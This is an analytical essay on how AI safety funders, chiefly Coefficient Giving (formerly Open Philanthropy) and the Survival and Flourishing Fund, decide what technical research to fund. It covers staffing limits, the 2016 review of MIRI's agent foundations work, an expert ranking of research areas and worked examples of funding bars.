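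There is some evidence that staff mattered in those less dependent areas. A colleague commented on Mendel's post that without him the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in interpretability and theory, because the colleague knew those areas much less well. The colleague said that Mendel had funded dozens of projects there and that many of the researchers wouldn't otherwise have worked on AI safety. The colleague also suspected that the team was neglecting other areas of similar size. This is a co-worker's praise in a recruitment thread, but it is specific about where one hire made a difference.

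Several kinds of data would help to separate the two explanations:

- **Earlier refusals.** Coefficient could check how many of the projects it funded in 2025 resembled ones it had refused or left unanswered in 2022 to 2024. Many close matches would point to a shortage of staff, especially if the earlier refusals had been for lack of time.
- **Growth by area.** If theory grew as fast as experiments on the newest models, progress in AI can't be the whole explanation.
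- **Other funders.** If funders whose staff hadn't changed also made many more technical grants, the research had probably become more attractive.
- **A blind review.** Outside reviewers could score refused proposals from 2023 alongside funded ones from 2025. If the older ones did about as well, Open Philanthropy had probably been missing good work.

Outsiders could attempt the second and third with public records, but only Coefficient has the refused proposals.

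Even these data might not settle the question, because other things changed in 2025. Emily Oehlsen, newly promoted to president, took over responsibility for AI work in March. Open Philanthropy was also considering whether to advise Good Ventures to spend much faster, as advanced AI seemed to be getting closer. More money could have lowered the standard for grants, though Mendel's report that impact per dollar held steady is evidence against this.

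The evidence supports both of Berger's causes but doesn't show which mattered more. Within about a year, a larger team found over 200 technical grants it considered worth making. This makes it hard to believe that the field had little worth funding in 2024, but many of the same projects may not have been possible in 2022. The lack of an Open Philanthropy grant in those years is, by itself, weak evidence against a technical agenda, because the funder had few people to examine it and has since said that its general view of technical research was out of date.

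### What the staff know

New staff may help only the research areas they understand. In a job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025), Coefficient Giving's team said it expected to rely significantly on grantmakers' own views about individual grants, and often about whole research agendas. After a year of rapid growth, the team still had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals.

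Mendel wrote that if the team wasn't doing something readers wished it would, there was a good chance it lacked the time to think about the idea or the expertise to tell good proposals from bad. Without that expertise, the team might read a proposal carefully and still be unable to say much about its value.

One critic, who had spoken with Coefficient three times, made a related complaint under Mendel's post. The critic thought Coefficient could fund work on what some experienced researchers see as the hardest parts of alignment, but mostly didn't because few of its grantmakers understood those researchers' reasoning. The critic also blamed the researchers, saying that many couldn't fairly describe the case for mainstream experimental work, and that most who talked to Coefficient wanted money for a particular project, which made frank discussion difficult.

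If the critic is right, hiring more people with similar backgrounds would do little for this kind of work, but hiring one grantmaker who understood it might help. Coefficient could reply that its grantmakers understand the arguments and find them unconvincing. The growth in technical grants is consistent with either explanation.

### Information security

Information security is a simpler case. It includes protecting a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, from theft. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had probably been too slow to hire dedicated staff for this work. Open Philanthropy had recognised the area's importance early, but for several years nobody there had been clearly responsible for it.

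Berger doesn't mention any disappointment with past information security grants or doubt about the value of the work, so this is a clearer case of neglect than technical research. If there had been several independent funders, it would have been more likely that at least one had somebody responsible for information security. But Berger doesn't say which projects went unfunded or whether good ones were available.

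By March 2025 Open Philanthropy had made a number of security grants and planned to put more dedicated effort into the area. When Muehlhauser appealed for applicants in May 2026, security was still one of the areas for which he wanted new staff to develop a strategy. Outsiders can't tell from Coefficient's published totals how much its security funding has changed, because the totals combine security with technical research and fieldbuilding.

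### Closed calls and larger grants in 2026

Applying for a grant doesn't always get easier when a funder has more to give. Coefficient Giving had hoped to keep its call for AI governance proposals open indefinitely, but closed it on 25 January 2026 to free staff for active grantmaking. It expected its governance giving to keep growing and said it would probably open more calls, but hadn't decided when.

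Coefficient Giving said in its March letter that helping to create an organisation takes far more work per dollar at first but can achieve more later. But the closure removed one way of getting staff's attention for an agenda they weren't already seeking out.

The technical call hadn't reopened either, and Coefficient Giving still listed it as closed in July 2026. The team's job advertisement had said that more staff might let it reopen the call regularly or even keep it open permanently. The team seems to plan another call. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* offers fellows work as junior grantmakers on the team, where they may review incoming proposals and draft parts of future calls.

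In a March letter, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff might put longer-term growth first. But in August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, slightly more than in all of 2025. It had hired more people, but had also shortened its investigations, simplified approval and made larger grants. So the earlier shortage of staff depended partly on how much work Coefficient chose to put into each grant.

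Coefficient hasn't published a separate figure for technical research in 2026, but two grants give some idea of the scale. The $160 million for Resolution is more than Coefficient's technical total for 2025. Mendel and a colleague also recommended over $70 million across two years for Redwood Research, an established laboratory that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. Together, the two grants come to about one and a half times the 2025 total. A few very large grants can use up a budget while taking little staff time, so we can't tell from the 2026 totals whether anyone now has more time for a small, unfamiliar agenda.

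## Agent foundations: a negative judgment with published reasons

Agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideal reasoning and of agents that pursue goals, is a clearer case of funders deliberately giving research low priority than technical safety research as a whole. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked outside experts to read recent work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had started the agenda, and then published its reasons for not funding an expansion of that work. It is harder to tell whether funders have re-examined the agenda since then or have mostly relied on the 2016 judgment.

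### An example: the digits of π

MIRI turned to full-time research on agent foundations in 2013. Its main aim, according to the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, is to learn how to design agents that reason well and behave as intended even in situations their programmers never imagined.

One of the problems is logical uncertainty. The definition of π settles every digit, including those so far along that no computer could ever reach them. Ordinary probability theory treats anything that follows logically from a reasoner's knowledge as certain, so for one of these digits it gives the correct value a probability of 1 and the other nine a probability of 0. But a reasoner who can't do the calculation doesn't know which value is correct. Most people would give each value 10 percent, and standard theory has no rule that explains why.

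Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, says that such a rule should respect both logic and patterns. The digit can't be both 3 and 5, so those two probabilities should add up to at most 1. If 3 and 5 have turned up equally often so far, the rule should treat them as equally likely later on, even without a proof. MIRI had a simple method for meeting each requirement, but the two methods conflicted. In 2016 its researchers found a more general method, called logical induction, that meets both.

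Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, didn't expect anyone to build practical AI systems out of formal logic. He argued that any generally intelligent system will face questions it has no time to work out fully, and that people are unlikely to make its reasoning reliable unless they understand in principle how such reasoning should work.

### What the reviewers read and concluded

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work especially difficult to evaluate, so it organised a review of five results that MIRI considered noteworthy:

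- a way for theorem-proving software to reason about proofs like its own;
- an unfinished paper by Vadim Kosoy on what makes an approximate answer a good one;
- a method for assigning probabilities that respect logic;
- a method for learning patterns when the answers may arrive after very long delays;
- logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

The selection favoured newer staff, because Open Philanthropy wanted to know what further hires might contribute.

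Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each of the four papers. The advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed the papers. MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep logical induction confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

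Open Philanthropy summarised the reviewers' verdicts without giving scores. Reviewers mostly found the work nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was the paper on theorem-proving software. Its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. Opinions of Kosoy's draft were very mixed. Open Philanthropy compared the five results, taken together, to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years.

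The advisers generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to reducing the risks of advanced AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Open Philanthropy called its view of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative". Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, was the most optimistic.

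The outside academics helped judge how much progress MIRI had made. The four advisers and Open Philanthropy's staff judged that other research had more potential, and they also met for a day to discuss it. This second judgment matters more when a funder is choosing between agendas, and it rested on fewer independent opinions than the list of reviewers suggests.

Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000. It was unsure of its assessment and thought MIRI would find it harder than most groups to get money from traditional sources. It also expected the grant to bring more people and more varied ideas into a small field, saw promise in MIRI's new machine learning research, and wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on the alignment problem. Even after a thorough review, Open Philanthropy thought one could make a case for giving anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

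### MIRI's reply

Before the reviews came in, Soares wrote down a prediction that each of the four papers had an 8 to 25 percent chance of impressing outside reviewers. MIRI also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without long conversations, whether or not it had made progress.

If MIRI was right about this, poor reviews are weak evidence that the work lacks value. Suppose valuable work gets a poor review 80 percent of the time, and work of little value gets one 95 percent of the time. A poor review then lowers the probability that the work is valuable from 30 percent to only 27 percent.

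A misunderstanding made matters worse. In a discussion of MIRI's 2016 fundraiser, Soares said the papers on respecting logic and on delayed answers were interesting mainly as a pair, because together they showed that two simple approaches clash. Neither paper was hard to produce, and one proof had taken less than a week. MIRI had also offered a paper on agents that predict one another, which Soares thought had at least a 40 percent chance of impressing outsiders, but it didn't meet Open Philanthropy's other criteria for the review.

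Gregory Lewis, in the same discussion, found these explanations unconvincing. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, and Lewis could hardly imagine MIRI getting a fairer hearing. If they were still unpersuaded, he thought it more likely that the research was misdirected or not very good. Soares accepted that he had explained MIRI's reasoning badly, and said he had been surprised by how little of it seemed obvious to Dewey.

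Better papers might not have ended the disagreement. Soares and the advisers agreed that engineers probably wouldn't have a strong, principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. Soares thought it would be very hard to make such systems safe without this understanding, and that basic research could influence which kind of AI arrived first. The advisers seemed more optimistic about present methods. One of them preferred work like fixing a popular learning algorithm that consistently overestimated how well its choices would turn out. Soares agreed that such work was useful but expected other machine learning researchers to do it anyway.

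A donor could therefore accept every criticism of the five results and still support the agenda, if they shared Soares's pessimism about present methods.

The review may also have influenced other donors. In 2015, gifts rather than grants had supplied about nine-tenths of MIRI's $1.6 million income. The fundraiser that began soon after the review raised $589,000, $160,000 short of its basic target. Lewis suspected that the review had discouraged some donors, while Soares suggested they might have expected Open Philanthropy to pay. Later gifts made up the shortfall, so any effect on MIRI's income that year was probably small.

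### One favourable review and a larger grant

Lewis bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable, and lost. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended giving MIRI $3.75 million over three years, more in total than the $3 million it had decided against a year earlier.

The increase had two main causes. A machine learning researcher whom others in the field regarded as outstanding had written a very positive review of logical induction, the one result that no outsider had reviewed in 2016. Open Philanthropy had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement. Its advisers' views on balance still left it sceptical of the research, but it now had a stronger case that the work had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable.

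One enthusiastic expert therefore helped raise MIRI's support from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year. This fits the evidence from other fields that an applicant's result depends heavily on who reads the proposal. It also weakens MIRI's suggestion that outsiders would rarely be impressed. But a funder that consults enough people will probably find an enthusiast even for poor work. At least 13 outside experts and advisers had by then assessed some of MIRI's research. If each independently had a 10 percent chance of greatly overrating it, there was a 75 percent chance that at least one would.

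Open Philanthropy's staff did not publicly reassess the agenda for the next large grant. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a grant of $2.65 million over two years and describes the pros and cons as largely unchanged. A separate committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy granted another $7.7 million in 2020, bringing its general support for MIRI since 2016 to $14.6 million.

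Only part of this money can have gone to agent foundations, because MIRI concentrated on a different, engineering-heavy programme from 2017 to 2020. Soares said in December 2020 that this programme had largely failed. The growing grants therefore don't show that Open Philanthropy had come to favour agent foundations, and the failure of the engineering work doesn't count against the theory.

### What Open Philanthropy invited in 2025

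According to Todd, most agent foundations work was below Open Philanthropy's funding bar by December 2024. He gave no specific reason and added that the funder was not infallible. MIRI was also one of the rationality groups that Good Ventures had stopped funding, so the lack of a grant to MIRI is now weak evidence about its research.

Open Philanthropy's most detailed recent statement is *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to its call for technical AI safety proposals. It invited theory about why neural networks generalise so well, and about how likely training is to produce a model that schemes against its developers. One of its favourite topics for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds was estimating the chance of misbehaviour too rare to find by testing. Proposals on how networks learn had to apply to realistic systems, and researchers had to check their claims against real networks.

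The guide also allowed proposals close to agent foundations, such as how to recognise an agent or which superintelligent minds would keep the same goals after reflecting on them. Open Philanthropy set a high bar for these proposals and advised people with another option to take it. Its reasons were that the topic had "historically exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability" and that the team might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones.

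The first reason is a criticism of the research, while the second concerns the staff's ability to evaluate it. A team that can't reliably recognise good proposals should be less confident that the field has few of them. It could still reasonably point to the field's slow progress, which outsiders can judge more easily than the merit of a new idea.

### MIRI gives up its own team

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* announced that public communication and policy were now MIRI's main priorities. That June, MIRI parted with its agent foundations team. In the comments under its June 2024 newsletter, an employee explained that MIRI's leaders no longer had enough hope in the research to support it themselves, though the employee was glad it existed.

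MIRI's leaders had a different reason for giving up, so their decision supports Open Philanthropy's judgment less than it seems to, even though few people knew the research better. MIRI had become pessimistic about technical alignment research in general, because it expected dangerous AI to arrive before anyone solved the problem. It still thought most other researchers were avoiding the hardest parts. Open Philanthropy thought other technical research was more promising and went on to fund much more of it. Someone who thinks there is more time than MIRI does could accept its account of the problem and still want to fund the theory.

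In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one MIRI employee, speaking personally, still considered the agent foundations team an excellent bet for its time.

The researchers then had to look for money themselves. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* in August 2024 that he had been out of a job for over a month and had not yet secured a grant. A new organisation, AFFINE, applied to SFF on behalf of several former MIRI researchers, but a person involved in AFFINE reported that it received only relatively small amounts.

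### Whether AI that proves theorems changes the case

One commenter on the June newsletter at first thought MIRI had made a serious mistake by dropping the team. The commenter wanted this kind of research to be ready for a period when AI could speed it up.

Resolution, a research organisation, made a similar argument for alignment theory as a whole in 2026. Its founders come from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and from Timaeus, which studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. They pointed to recent mathematical research by AI models, including the refutation of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and thought it was now time to bet on automated research that combines theory with experiments. Theory would also help people filter the results, because a proof can rule out mistakes that experiments would miss.

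Resolution lists agent foundations among its interests and suggests that some of the agenda's ideas could improve the training of today's language models. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution may therefore pay for some agent foundations work. That wouldn't show that Coefficient had changed its mind about the agenda, because agent foundations is one small entry on a long list of areas, and Resolution planned to start with only some of them.

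AI that proves theorems mostly addresses the complaint about slow progress. But according to Soares, the difficult step for MIRI in 2016 was noticing which problem to formalise, not proving theorems. Resolution's founders likewise suspect that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and when they launched, they thought the best human researchers still had better judgment about such choices than AI models did. Faster proofs would therefore help most in areas that already have clearly stated conjectures.

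Proving a theorem faster also doesn't make it more relevant to neural networks, which was the advisers' main doubt. Automation is a better answer to MIRI's reason for leaving, which was that the agenda needed more time than the world had. If AI can do decades of theoretical work in a few years, there may be enough time.

### Has anyone looked again?

Open Philanthropy's 2016 page mainly reflects the opinions of Dewey, Nick Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, none of whom ran the technical programme by 2025. A new grantmaker who hears that experts once found agent foundations unpromising has good reason to spend their time on something else. Each later refusal can then seem to confirm the first, although nobody has re-examined the question. The 2016 review, the low standing in 2024 and the high bar in 2025 may therefore count for little more than one independent judgment.

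The 2025 judgment seems to have been at least partly fresh. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* says that staff drew up the list of areas with technical advisers. The guide cites post-2016 research on identifying agents. It also links, as an example of useful conceptual writing, to an explanation of a research agenda by Kosoy, whose draft had divided the reviewers in 2016. Someone on the team had evidently read recent work in and around the field. But Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published another review like the one in 2016, and a team that doubted its own expertise would have had trouble carrying one out alone.

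A second review would also take time that a grantmaker could spend on other grants. A grantmaker who directs $31 million in a working year of 2,000 hours directs $15,500 an hour. In the 100 hours that Dewey spent on agent foundations, that grantmaker could now direct about $1.6 million, roughly a year of the larger grant that Open Philanthropy considered in 2016. Such a funder may be sensible to rely on an old judgment even if it has a fair chance of being wrong. A smaller funder with more time per dollar could review the agenda again.

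In 2016 Open Philanthropy expected to do a deeper reassessment after two years, and to renew its support only if it saw a stronger case for the research, good results from the machine learning agenda or some other new benefit. The positive review in 2017 came before the two years were up, and by 2019 a committee was setting the grant amount. The grants continued, but the public record doesn't show whether the planned reassessment of agent foundations took place.

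### What later events can tell us

The table compares the main claims from 2016 with what has happened since.

| Claim in 2016 | Later evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI had made limited progress | Logical induction impressed a leading machine learning researcher | Whether it will help make any AI system safer |
| The work would help least if deep learning led to advanced AI soon | Deep learning produced today's most capable models | Whether theory could still make such models safer |
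| Basic research could change which kind of AI came first (Soares) | Deep learning kept its lead | Whether a much larger effort would have changed this |
| Powerful AI would be very hard to make safe without principled understanding (Soares) | Resolution's founders also doubt that AI companies' experiments will give enough confidence | Whether present methods will work on superintelligent systems |

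The success of deep learning is good evidence for the advisers' picture of how AI would develop. It is weaker evidence for their low opinion of agent foundations, because Soares thought the world would be in serious danger without a more principled kind of AI, and had never claimed that such AI was likely by default. We can't tell from present models whether he was right, since his argument concerns systems more capable than people.

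The later events also don't show what the agenda would have produced with more money. MIRI was spending about $1.75 million in 2016 and employed seven technical researchers, and it soon shifted most of its attention to other work. A field that small could make slow progress because its problems are intractable or because few people are working on them.

SFF's evaluators gave AFFINE little, and MIRI's leaders chose to stop for their own reasons. Both facts weaken the case for structural neglect, because they suggest that many independent funders would not have been eager to support the work. But UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* shows that alignment research now has government money too, and Resolution can afford to hire theorists whom MIRI let go. Resolution's research directors will choose their own staff and projects. If they leave out agent foundations despite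 having ample money and the expertise to judge it, that will be better evidence against the agenda than another refusal from a funder that doubts its ability to assess it.

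## Comparing grants with expert rankings and with the next dollar

Open Philanthropy's doubts about agent foundations came from a handful of advisers and staff. An outsider can check whether other researchers share such doubts, about this agenda or any other, by looking at how they rank the field's agendas. An outsider can also look at what another funder's evaluators would fund with a little more money. Both comparisons can be made without waiting for a funder to enter or leave.

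### How researchers rank the areas

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published a ranking of technical research areas in May 2025. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided the field into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Only 53 did, about half of them academics and most of the rest from companies or nonprofits.

Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated the areas within them. For each area they said how far they agreed with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

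- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to give each area a score out of 25. They left out 29 areas with fewer than three ratings on either question and ranked the other 76.

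Forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow ranked first, with a score of 21.25. It was followed by tests of whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, tests for deception and scheming, monitoring of AI agents, and tests of hacking ability. Mathematical theories of how neural networks learn ranked at the bottom, and the study of how a network's error changes as its weights change had the lowest score, 4.67.

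The exact order means little. Three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it a 5. If one had given it a 3, the area would have dropped to sixth. Different people also rated different categories, so an area may rank higher partly because its raters were more generous. Comparisons within a category are safer because mostly the same people rated all the areas in it.

### Setting the ranking beside a map of the field

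To see whether money follows the ranking, we need to know who works on each agenda and who funds them. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a project of Arb Research, lists outputs for each agenda and, for many of them, funders and a rough number of full-time staff. It does not give each agenda's total funding.

The reviewers used only public information and spent about two hours on each entry. One commenter complained that the entry on their group's work listed titles that didn't exist. A researcher listed in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* corrected its staff estimate from 1–10 to about 2. The staff numbers are therefore useful only where the differences are large.

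The table pairs four areas from the survey with the closest agendas on the map. The pairings are approximate because the two sources divide the field differently.

| Area in the survey | Rank (of 76) | Importance | Tractability | Closest agenda on the map | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | 2 | 4.67 | 4.33 | Weapons evaluations | 10–50 |
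| Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 7 | 4.43 | 4.14 | Tools for aligning multiple AIs | 10–15 |
| Embedded agency | 59 | 3.55 | 3.09 | Tiling agents | 1–10 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | Reverse engineering | 100–200 |

Multi-agent research, which studies what happens when many AI systems interact, accounted for three of the top 11 areas in the survey. Yet the map lists only 10 to 15 people working on tools for it and about 10 on theory, with some names on both lists. It also lists Coefficient Giving, Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation as funders of the tools, so the largest funder hasn't excluded this work. The area may be small because few people can do the work or have proposed good projects.

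The survey can't settle this, because respondents didn't have to say who would spend the extra $10 million. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, $5 million a year would pay for 25 more people, and the number working on multi-agent tools would have to roughly triple. A high rank shows that some researchers want more work in an area, but not that a funder could find 25 good people to do it.

Some areas rank lower because they need larger projects. Controlling access to AI models scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, which put it 44th. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, a separate ranking, also found that many of the most important security measures are among the hardest to carry out. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments could pay for such work. A philanthropist might decline to fund it without thinking it unimportant.

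Embedded agency, a part of agent foundations, ranked low and has few staff. It is the study of how an agent can reason about a world it is part of. Eleven people rated it, and on average they leaned towards calling it important but were close to neutral on whether $10 million would help. Decision theory, another part of the agenda, ranked 53rd. These raters had all chosen the category for theoretical work, so if researchers tend to favour work close to their own, the scores are probably generous. These results give Open Philanthropy's judgment some support.

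The support is limited, though. Some of the eleven may work on rival approaches in the same category, such as proving mathematically that an AI system is safe. The two-year horizon also disadvantages slow theoretical work, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. And $5 million a year is nearly three times what MIRI was spending in 2016. Respondents may have doubted that such a small field could use that much money well but still thought $500,000 would help.

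The ranking also can't explain why some areas have so many more staff than others. Feature and circuit analysis, an attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network do, ranked one place below embedded agency. Yet the map shows 100 to 200 people reverse engineering networks, and it lists the funders of one popular method as "everyone, roughly". A funder who cited the survey as a reason to refuse embedded agency would have to explain why it didn't also apply to interpretability.

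One possible explanation is that the experts were divided. Feature and circuit analysis had the second-highest disagreement of all the areas, so it probably had some strong supporters, and a funder might reasonably side with them. Embedded agency wasn't among the ten most disputed areas. Another possible explanation is that AI companies pay for much of the interpretability research and may have commercial reasons to do so.

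### Why the respondents are not independent judges

Past grants affect who is available to answer a survey. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people whose papers they had cited as examples of each area. An unfunded area produces fewer papers, and some of its researchers leave for funded ones. The people who remain in the field then have good reason to think the funded areas are the promising ones, and many depend on the same few funders for their next grant.

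The organisations behind the survey and the map also have ties to funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) includes $183,000 for IAPS, and Coefficient Giving paid for the map. I have seen no sign that either funder influenced the results, but when researchers and funders agree, these shared influences may be part of the reason. A high rank for an area that the main funders avoid would be more informative, because the respondents would be disagreeing with the people who pay for the field.

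Missing areas are a further problem. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas because they had too few ratings, not because the ratings were low. These include tests of whether AI can automate AI research, and ways to stop AI from concentrating power. Respondents also suggested 16 research directions that weren't on the list. The map's *Methodology* likewise warns that the absence of a paper or researcher is not strong evidence against them.

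### How the S-process divides money

SFF has a more direct way of comparing groups, which asks how much good the next dollar would do. It calls this the S-process, where S stands for simulation. The process runs as follows:

1. Applicants usually need a speculation grant first, a fast grant from one of the people to whom SFF gives a budget for this. According to the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one.
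2. Each evaluator, whom SFF calls a recommender, states how valuable the first dollar to each group would be and how the value of further dollars falls.
3. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their numbers.
4. The funder, Jaan Tallinn, states in a similar way how much he values letting each recommender direct more money.
5. Software uses all these numbers to simulate many ways of delegating the budget, and turns the results into recommended grants.
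6. Tallinn can make final adjustments before SFF publishes the recommendations.

A simplified example shows how this works when recommenders disagree. Recommenders A and B each direct $200,000 and take turns giving $100,000 at a time. The table shows, in arbitrary units, how much good each recommender thinks the next $100,000 would do at two groups.

| Next $100,000 | A on the evaluations group | A on the theory group | B on the evaluations group | B on the theory group |
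|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Second | 8 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Third | 6 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A first funds the evaluations group, which A values at 10, and B first funds the theory group, which B values at 9. On their second turns, A funds the evaluations group again, valuing this grant at 8, and B funds the theory group again, valuing this grant at 7. Each group ends up with $200,000.

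If the two had averaged their numbers, the evaluations group would have received $300,000 and the theory group $100,000. If every grant had needed a value of at least 3 from both, the theory group would have received nothing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund means to avoid that outcome, and its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* says the process favours work that at least one recommender is excited about over work that all of them like. Each recommender therefore acts a little like a separate small funder, though they all spend one donor's money.

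The same numbers imply that, with another $200,000, A would give the evaluations group its third $100,000 and B would give the theory group its third.

### Where the recommenders disagreed

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) divides its recommenders into three tracks, Main, Freedom and Fairness, and publishes what each track recommended. It also publishes the choices of a simulated recommender based on the average of all recommenders. Recommendations can differ greatly between tracks. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1,002,000 for the research organisation PIBBSS from the Freedom Track and $12,000 from the Main Track. Almost all of this money was a matching pledge, which PIBBSS would receive only if other donors also gave.

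A small grant from one track doesn't necessarily mean that its recommenders rated the group poorly, because another track may already have met most of the group's needs. Conflicts of interest can also reduce a grant. MIRI received $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track and only $46,000 from the Main Track, but two of the six Main Track recommenders, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, led MIRI and presumably couldn't support it.

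In 2024 the Main Track recommended nothing for Sam Eisenstat's agent foundations research, and the Freedom Track recommended $103,000. In 2025, when Soares and Bourgon were on the Main Track, Eisenstat's total was $593,000. AFFINE got $244,000 that year for two projects, and John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on closely related theory, got $488,000 between them. These 2025 amounts add up to about $1.3 million, or 4 percent of the round.

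So agent foundations did find some support outside Coefficient, more than AFFINE's small grants alone would suggest. But two of the twelve recommenders came from the organisation that started the agenda, so this round doesn't show what a new and unconnected group of evaluators would have done.

### The 2024 round and the next $10 million

SFF expected to give between $5 million and $15 million in its main 2024 round but gave $19.86 million. Todd, one of the recommenders, attributed the extra money to the good opportunities that Good Ventures' withdrawal had left.

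However, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) often gives more than it expects to. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists nine earlier rounds, at least five of which exceeded their estimates, including one that gave $21 million instead of $10 million. SFF gave about $42 million over two rounds in 2023, including $9.6 million from a partner programme, compared with $24 million over two rounds in 2024. The 2024 overshoot is therefore weak evidence that that year's opportunities were unusually good.

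Testimony from someone who has recommended grants in more than one round is a little stronger. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls seeing few great opportunities when he was first a recommender in 2021, but many in 2024. Good Ventures' withdrawal is only one possible reason, since the field also grew a great deal between those years.

After the round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) simulated what its recommenders would have done with more money and published the results for other donors in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024). In the simulation, the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building nonprofit, would have received another $320,000 from an extra $5 million, or $640,000 from an extra $10 million. MATS would have received $220,000 or $440,000, and Eisenstat's programme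 $70,000 or $130,000. METR would have received nothing from an extra $5 million and $120,000 from an extra $10 million.

Todd cautions that the recommenders put less thought into this margin. The list also includes both groups that got money from Open Philanthropy, such as MATS, and groups that didn't, such as the Center for AI Safety. It shows which groups were next in line at SFF, but not whether some of them had to be better than others to get money from any funder.

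### Whether everyone faces the same bar

Todd estimated that groups in the areas Good Ventures had left or wasn't fully funding faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the 2024 round. A group's bar here is the lowest bar among the funders willing to consider it. If Good Ventures requires at least 1 unit of good per dollar and SFF requires 2, a group that both will consider needs to reach 1, and a group that only SFF will consider needs to reach 2.

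Suppose six projects cost $1 million each. A large donor has $3 million but will consider only three of them, and a small donor has $1 million and looks for projects the large donor leaves out.

| Good per dollar | Will the large donor consider it? | What happens | If both budgets were open to every project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Yes | Funded | Funded |
| 2.5 | No | Funded by the small donor | Funded |
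| 2.0 | Yes | Funded | Funded |
| 1.8 | No | Not funded | Funded |
| 1.2 | Yes | Funded | Not funded |
| 1.1 | No | Not funded | Not funded |

The weakest funded project is worth 1.2 among those the large donor will consider and 2.5 among those it won't, so the bar is about twice as high for the second group. The project worth 1.8 is unfunded even though one worth 1.2 is funded. Funders' judgment of its value can't explain this, and it would be funded if the same $4 million were open to every project. The project worth 1.1 would be unfunded either way. A higher bar therefore shows that some good projects in an area are unfunded because of the restriction, but not that any particular unfunded project is one of them.

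If the weakest funded projects on both sides were worth about the same, the remaining projects would be unfunded because someone had judged them less valuable. That judgment could still be wrong, and other funders might not share it, but the same standard would apply to every project. The comparison also covers only projects that somebody examined, so a funder could apply one standard and still leave many good proposals unread.

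The main difficulty is that Good Ventures and SFF's recommenders may not measure value in the same way. If Good Ventures valued the example project at 0.9 per dollar rather than 1.8, it would see no reason to fund it. SFF's recommenders would then be mistaking a disagreement about value for an unequal bar. Good Ventures may also count drawbacks that SFF's recommenders leave out, such as the attention its leaders must give to a controversial grant.

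Coefficient's multiplier of 2 to 5 for outside donors avoids part of this problem, because the adviser judged both sets of grants by its own standards. With matching money excluded, the multiplier could mean projects 1.5 to 3 times as good, which is the same as Todd's range. Both estimates suggest a real gap, but I put little weight on their agreement, since Todd doesn't show his calculation either and the two cover different groups at different times.

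Neither estimate applies equally to everything on Todd's list of unfunded areas. For groups that had lost access to the largest donor, such as many conservative think tanks, a higher bar at SFF suggests structural neglect. Agent foundations projects may well have faced a higher bar too, but for most of them the cause was disagreement about their value rather than a rule about who could apply.

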